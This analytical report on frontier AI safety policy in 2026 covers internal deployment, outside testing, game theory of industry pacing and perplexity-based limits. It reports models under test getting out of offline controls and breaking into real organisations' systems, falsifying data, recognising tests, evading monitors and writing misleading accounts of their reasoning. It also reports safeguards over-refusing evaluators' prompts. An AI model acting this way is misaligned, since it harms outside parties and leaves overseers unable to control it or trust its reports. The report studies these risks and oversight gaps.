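Anthropic's claim of about 55% fewer wrongful blocks in Fable 5.2 is hard to assess without knowing how many remain. A developer can also cut wrongful blocks by making its classifier either more accurate or more lenient, and leniency lets more attackers through. Anthropic would need to publish the share of harmful requests blocked before and after the change to show which it had done. In the example above, a 55% cut would spare about 2,750 legitimate users, but about 96% of flags would still fall on legitimate users.

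Averages also don't show which users are most affected. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* notes that Anthropic's early figure of fewer than 5% of sessions means little to people whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is built to detect.

### What outside testers could check before launch

OpenAI gave outside testers more access to Astra than customers get, but some had very little time. Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days and could read its reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's own alignment tests.

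AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI could not complete its tests of how Astra would use them when working as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether monitoring works overall. It also tested only a narrow range of misbehaviour.

Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which makes weaknesses easier to find. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it reduces the model's ability. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking ability, describes only capability tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so its results don't show how well the safeguards work.

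Testers could not measure before launch how many users would be malicious or how often the monitors would interrupt honest work, because both depend on what the public does with the model.

Readers of the launch announcement also learned little about the outside findings. OpenAI's summary that day described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't mention AISI's supply-chain result, which appeared only in the much longer system card. AISI published its own account, including the 29.2% figure, 25 days after the launch.

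Safeguards can interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to an older model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to the older model was 100%. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because of Anthropic's data retention policy. AISI avoids such refusals by switching off developers' cyber classifiers, but its results then apply to the model rather than the product customers use. Testers need access both with and without safeguards, as SecureBio had for its biology tests of Astra.

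## Whether withholding a model reduces risk when the developer still uses it

A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to release can still use it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February. Withholding a model denies criminals public access to it, but the model could still break out of a test, a thief could still copy the weights, and the company could still use the model to build a stronger one.

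### Which risks fall, stay or rise

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) traces the dangers of an internal model to the model misbehaving on its own and to employees or contractors abusing their access. It recommends that developers report on means, motive and opportunity for both. A model has the means if it is capable enough to do the harm. Evidence of motive comes from tests and past incidents, and opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how closely staff watch it.

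Withholding a model from customers changes none of these inside the company. Opportunity is often greater there, because an internal model may have access to training systems, safety tests and its own weights, which a customer's agent normally doesn't.

| Risk | Effect of keeping the model internal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Falls sharply | Outsiders can't send the model requests |
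| Copying by distillation | Falls | Rivals can't collect the model's outputs and train on them |
| Misuse by staff | Stays | Employees keep their access, sometimes to versions without the usual refusals |
| Theft of the weights | Stays about the same | The developer has to protect the weights either way |
| Unauthorised actions by the model | Falls outside the company, stays inside it | Fewer agents run, but they may have wider permissions |
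| Sabotage of later models | Stays, and rises if the model does more of the research | The model helps produce its successors' code, data and tests |
| Faults that nobody notices | Rises | Fewer outsiders test or use the model |

Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But a thief gains more from stealing it. Stealing a public model lets the thief use it without its safeguards, while stealing an internal model also gives the thief abilities that defenders may never have seen.

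Withholding a model can also bring the next one closer if the developer uses the withheld model for research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't mean that research went four times as fast. If staff work takes half of a project's time and waiting for computers takes the other half, making the staff four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6). That would still shorten a year's work to seven and a half months.

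Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors. Withholding a model is therefore not always a sign of caution.

### The breaches of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them on hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release, with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. OpenAI had at first named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and "pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers.

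So OpenAI was already withholding the model that did most of the damage. The model was also less protected than a product would have been, because OpenAI had not extended all its product safeguards to internal tests. OpenAI later tested for the same kind of behaviour and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate at which models compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff over a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is for the monitor OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of studying the incident, so it may overstate what the company could have caught in July.

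OpenAI staff also missed chances to act. In late May, one team noticed an agent reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access on. The models therefore mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise.

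The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as an internal research model not intended for general release, stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases, but they suggest that an unreleased model isn't necessarily worse behaved than those on sale.

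Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and the cause was again a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran.

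Another OpenAI breach went unreported for 12 weeks. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation opened non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and saw no personal health records. The company learnt of the breach in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

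| Incident | Status of the model | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | In testing; the main model was for internal research only, but GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model | Product safeguards, a working monitor, or a faster response to earlier alerts |
| Anthropic, from April | In testing; Anthropic also supplied Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 to customers, but not the research model | Checking that the test was offline |
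| Meta, disclosed in August | In testing | Checking that the test was offline |
| Google, May | In testing | Checking that the test was offline |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June | Unreleased and in testing | Monitoring that stopped the agent when it reached non-public data |

A restriction on release would not have prevented any of these breaches, because in every case the developer or its contractor was running the model. Stricter release rules could lead to more such tests, since developers need test results to decide whether a model is safe to sell. OpenAI could have avoided its July breach by not training the research model, or by testing it in an environment that contained it.

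### The dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on internal debates at the two companies, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said many employees no longer believe their company's strongest models can be released safely. They also described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

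That is a large number of sources for a news report, but readers can't tell how many work at each company, which models they have seen, or how typical their views are. The claim about hidden reasoning fits OpenAI's published finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors. The claim that some models may be impossible to control goes well beyond the published evidence. The sources also disagreed about whether the problems can be fixed.

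An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That addresses the fear that executives will release a dangerous model for profit, but does little about the worry over what the model does inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had already delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back again "even when it costs us".

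Mills describes a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would address misuse by the public, but not the employees' main complaint, which is that nobody can reliably control the models. A model that deceives its monitors can do so whether or not it has customers. Internal-only use would also give only a few companies access to the most powerful AI, and Charnock and colleagues list concentration of power within laboratories among the risks of internal deployment.

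A developer could also sell narrow products in business, science and mathematics instead of open access to the model. A customer might receive a finished proof, for example, without being able to give the model other instructions. This would prevent most public misuse, and it works best when the buyer can check the result. Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, but a large piece of software is much harder to check because a hidden flaw could survive an ordinary review. The developer would still be running the full model, and Business Today reports researchers' warnings that even internal testing and use carry risks.

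Some employees want the companies to stop training new models entirely. This is the only one of the three options that would prevent the next, more capable model from existing. It would not make the current models safe, so the companies would still need rules for how their staff use them.

### What outsiders can't see

The public has seen some of what these models can produce. According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. These results suggest that internal models are much more capable than public ones. But the results reveal very little about what permissions the models have, whether they respect limits, or how much of the companies' AI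 research they now do.

This ignorance matters because public use is one way people find faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that internal deployment lacks this pressure. The breaches of 2026 support the argument. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed the breach.

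Outsiders therefore depend on the developer to look for problems and report them. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search the records. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google confirmed the May breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google says the model stopped before doing further damage, but it had already entered three companies' systems.

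The developer can also limit what outside investigators examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, from which investigators would have learned more about how the company responds to trouble.

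The law fills only part of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, so it may not cover the research model behind most of the breach. California's SB 53 does cover internal use. Developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk from internal models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the protections.

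Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model evade it. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up. Describing how staff use a model can also reveal valuable methods.

These reasons justify keeping some details from the public, but not from everyone. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish short summaries and share sensitive details confidentially with regulators and trusted outsiders. The summaries could cover which tasks internal models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and how they score on a few standard tests, with new scores after each major update or every 90 days. Confidential access can work well. David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system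 for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which gave the company a chance to fix them.

Under confidential review, the public has to trust the reviewers and can't see whether the company acted on their advice. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, responded to Mills's report by saying that Americans deserve to hear from the worried employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If the employees testified under their own names, others could better judge their claims, and the employees wouldn't have to publish the details of any monitor.

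The case for secrecy is weakest for incidents. The owner of a system needs to know that an agent has entered it so that they can change passwords and check for damage, and the notice need not reveal anything useful to an attacker. OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations immediately, even if its information is incomplete. In August, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure for evaluations of frontier models. Unlike restrictions on release, such standards would have covered the breaches of 2026.

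### Whether internal use should have the lower bar

Developers generally ask for less evidence before using a model internally than before selling it. OpenAI kept this approach in its November requirements, under which it needs more evidence of alignment as it widens access.

Developers have good reasons to apply fewer safeguards to internal use than to commercial release. A company has far fewer employees than customers, can train and supervise its employees, and can shut down its own systems quickly. It also has to test a model with some safeguards off, so requiring every safeguard before the first test would make that test less informative.

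The size of the public audience is the best of these reasons, but a higher risk per task inside the company can offset it. Suppose customers would give a model 1,000 tasks for every internal one. If each task carried the same risk, customer use would cause 1,000 times as many incidents as internal use. If only the public version had protections, and they made an incident 100 times less likely, customer use would cause ten times as many. If each internal incident also did ten times as much damage, because the agent could reach weights or training code, the expected damage from the two kinds of use would be equal.

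The factor of 100 comes from OpenAI's hacking test and may be much smaller for ordinary work, and the other numbers are assumptions. The calculation still shows how a company can lose the advantage of having few users if it gives its strongest models wide permissions and weak safeguards.

It would therefore make more sense to base safety requirements on what a model can do and access than on whether its user is a customer. A model tested with its safeguards off should run in an environment that the developer has checked is sealed. Anthropic writes that such tests are safe only with proper containment. For routine office work, staff rarely need a version with fewer protections than customers get. An agent that can change the training code for the next model should meet stricter requirements than most products, because a mistake or act of sabotage could pass into every later model. Charnock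 and colleagues suggest disclosing what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which would be a useful measure of this risk.

The length of internal use also matters. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. A lower standard for internal use is easier to defend when it applies only until a release review, but if companies begin to reserve their best models for themselves, they may never conduct that review. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing why the model is safe to deploy. If the model stays internal, this report might be the only formal safety argument that outsiders can examine.

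Strict limits on internal use would slow some safety research, because researchers need access to the strongest models to study how they fail. Developers can reduce this delay by approving each use separately. A safety team could study a model in a sealed environment while the company waits for better evidence before letting the same model write code for its successor.

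## Whether one developer can slow down alone

A developer that sets itself stricter limits takes on the disadvantages alone, even though everyone benefits if those limits prevent harm. It may also lose customers and staff to rivals that keep going. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and Altman agreed, yet both their companies released new models that same month. Both men may have been sincere. Game theory offers a simple explanation of why companies that would all prefer to slow down might not.

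### Why both race

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or pace (develop AI only as fast as their safety work allows). The invented numbers below are scores for how each developer fares, counting profit and safety together, with A's score first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to pace doesn't solve it, because each developer still gains by breaking the promise.

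Racing beats pacing by 1 point in both columns, so an expected penalty of more than 1 for racing makes pacing the better choice. The penalty itself has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch a racing developer half the time, and 10 if they catch it one time in ten, while no penalty will deter racing if nobody can detect it.

Repeated dealings can also help sustain cooperation. Suppose each developer paces until the other races, and then races for good. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. Let d be the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. Pacing forever is worth 3/(1 − d), and breaking the arrangement is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), so pacing is better if d is above 1/3. Cooperation is harder to sustain when detection is slow. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, d has to be above about 0.58 (the square root of 1/3).

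The threat of retaliation works only on a developer that expects the competition to continue. A developer that thinks the first company to automate AI research will win for good gives almost no weight to later rounds of competition. Anthropic comes close to this view in its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

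### Where the model is too simple

The score of 0 for pacing alone is probably too low. A developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, as OpenAI did in September, so most of the loss comes later, if the next model is late. If pacing alone scores 1.5 instead, a developer whose rival races does better by pacing (1.5) than by racing too (1), but it would still rather race if its rival paced. One developer would then probably pace while the other raced.

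Safety can also attract customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. He makes a similar claim about recruitment in his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

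The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, and thezvi points out that candidates may also tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. Customers pay mainly for the kinds of safety they can use. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its records, but it has little reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would hit its competitors just as hard.

The score of 4 for racing against a cautious rival may be too high. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. For a developer that believes this, racing alone might be worth only 2. That developer would pace if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to pace too (3p > 2p + 1 − p). Such developers need reliable evidence about each other more than they need penalties.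 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects voluntary cooperation to go better if outside evaluators work permanently inside each company.

The model also leaves out what a developer might do with a stronger AI system besides sell it. Pachocki wrote in September that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). A cautious developer that stops would leave the work on those defences to others. Pachocki added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

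### What the companies stand to lose

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives the revenue and commitments from Anthropic's filing. Part-year figures like these are usually unaudited, though companies are legally liable for serious misstatements in a prospectus.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less reliable. The figures for its third quarter and latest funding round come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC reporting based partly on unnamed sources.

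| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Profit or loss, on each company's adjusted measure | $1.6 billion operating profit in the first half | $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter |
| Latest fundraising | $107.3 billion, including a $26 billion private sale of shares | $15 billion |
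| Valuation | About $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading | $1.25 trillion |
| Computing commitments | About $900 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | Expected in 2027 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but mostly because bonds that investors can convert into shares rose in value, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

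Anthropic's computing commitments make a long pause expensive. It owes $70.7 billion of the total within 12 months of 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate (4 × $17 billion = $68 billion). It can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, so a pause that cut sales would leave much of the bill unchanged. Its customers can leave more easily. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many large clients have no long-term contract and that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

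Both companies could still afford to stop for a few months. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it went public. OpenAI said it had a similar amount on its balance sheet at the end of September. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Running out of money is therefore a smaller danger than falling behind, particularly for OpenAI, which hopes to go public next year.

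### Whether pausing has cost anyone customers

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company's revenue is only indirect evidence for this claim.

OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, despite its two-week pause in August. But at the end of November its annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The sources blamed much of this on the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

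That explanation can't cover October, because GPT-6.2 came out only in mid-November. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have slowed OpenAI's growth somewhat that month, particularly as Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in late September. Price cuts on its cheaper models, which The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes, may also have slowed growth. None of these reports identifies customers who left because of a pause.

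Anthropic had a slow third quarter by its own standards. thezvi attributes this to disappointing models, customers' concerns about data retention with its Fable models, seasonal effects and competition from Astra. He doesn't list the company's summer pause in riskier training as a cause. After Opus 5.5 came out, he judged Anthropic's models clearly the best available. Which developer leads can change within weeks for reasons unrelated to pausing, so the effect of a short pause is hard to detect.

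Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for slowing down. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model. Three days later Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price, compared with 17% at the end of their first day of trading. Many other things affect share prices, though, and customers won't notice the delay until the next model is late.

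### How competition entered the written policies

The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

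The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This makes sense for misuse if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because one company's uncontrolled agent doesn't make another's less dangerous.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If two developers each had to stay more protective than the other, neither could use the clause to undercut the other. But if a third developer with no such rule released a model with very weak safeguards, the clause would let OpenAI lower its own safeguards to just above that level, provided it judged the added risk small.

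Anthropic had promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the model, a developer that keeps an unconditional promise gets a payoff of 0 whenever its rival races, and the rival can race without fear of retaliation. A promise to slow down if others do gives rivals a better reason to cooperate, but only if they know what the developer will do once they agree.

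Anthropic's prospectus gives little reason to expect the company to slow down alone. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any further pacing to apply across the industry. The prospectus states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

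In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that delay would forgo large benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer do so. Anthropic's strategy depends on having enough influence for rivals to copy its practices, which is another reason not to fall far behind.

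In reply, thezvi argues that Anthropic can set an example from second place, and that its own racing pushes others to race. He also finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. He wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined. The answer would show whether competition is what prevents a pause, because a developer that would refuse even then prefers to continue and so isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

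Other critics went further in an open letter the week of the listing, accusing Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September, joined a protest outside its offices and called for a ban on self-improving AI.

Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its prospectus suggested. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready, though smaller-scale research continues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

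Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has nevertheless paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to the same report. One developer can therefore slow down alone for a while, at least when it has a strong product on sale and plenty of cash.

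### Proposals to slow down together

In July, before their chief executives acted, 1,134 employees of rival developers including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatures suggests that many employees at competing companies would prefer the outcome in the top-left cell of the table, but they don't set their companies' release dates.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies:

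- give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's
- agree with other developers in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress
- support an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic adopted the first proposal alone, and Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk also backed the essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies could still use those abilities to build the next models.

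Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, focuses on that loop. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work once the company has found it safe for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

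The wait limits the speed of fully automated AI research. If each model had to help build the next, and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. The 14-day trial is too short to limit research much, but it lets Anthropic find out what it loses by waiting.

The essay's other principles for legislation are:

- compulsory risk assessments, including at the start of training and internal use
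- compulsory outside testing and audits
- evaluators inside each company
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities

Amodei would apply all five principles only to companies at or near the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that such rules let established companies write the terms and shut newcomers out.

### Perplexity as a limit

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of progress. In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

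Suppose a model reads three tokens one at a time. Before each one appears, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it gives the three correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these three probabilities. Their product is 1/64, so the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

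OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. The two models in the example would score about 1.39 and 0.69 with natural logarithms, the usual choice. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives several scores from OpenAI's tests on its internal code. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
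|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An OpenAI model posed open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Next expected range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Developers can't write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of, and Pachocki stresses that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. A limit on perplexity would make developers stop at an agreed point even if their tests hadn't found anything dangerous. It would also cover improvements from better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would not.

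Pachocki wants developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He considers this urgent. He thinks AI-driven research could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and he expects current ways of checking alignment to become less reliable.

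However, perplexity measures pre-training, and reinforcement learning or longer reasoning can make a model far more capable without improving its score. In OpenAI's data, thezvi found little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 and given developers a reason to put more effort into the training it didn't cover. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants limits based on other measurements as well.

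Scores from different developers are also hard to compare because developers use different test data and different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 100 tokens, and the model's average log score is 0.8. Another splits the same file into 80 tokens, and a second model averages 1.0. Both models predicted the file equally well (100 × 0.8 = 80 × 1.0), but the first appears better because its average is lower. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer but not of the test data.

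Microsoft was able to publish a comparable score because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers would need a shared test set that stayed secret, since a model trained on it would score far too well.

Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can also predict text well and still behave badly. These problems matter less for a speed limit, which is meant to set when to stop and check a model, than for a test meant to certify that the model is safe.

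On 30 November, Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as a shared measure in "People must remain in control of the future". They want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and to relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Those gaps matter because an agreement without checks or penalties changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

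### Competition law, China and the developers who haven't joined

Competition law can hinder an agreement, because rivals that agree to delay products or limit output may look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Developers take less legal risk by publishing their scores independently, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, than by jointly promising not to build anything better. OpenAI has suggested using the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, as a basis for discussing perplexity.

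Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown of that length would use up the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. In thezvi's view, the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers would advance the frontier themselves.

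The export controls make an agreement with China harder to reach, because a proposal to slow down together is less attractive to Beijing when it comes with measures to keep China behind. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

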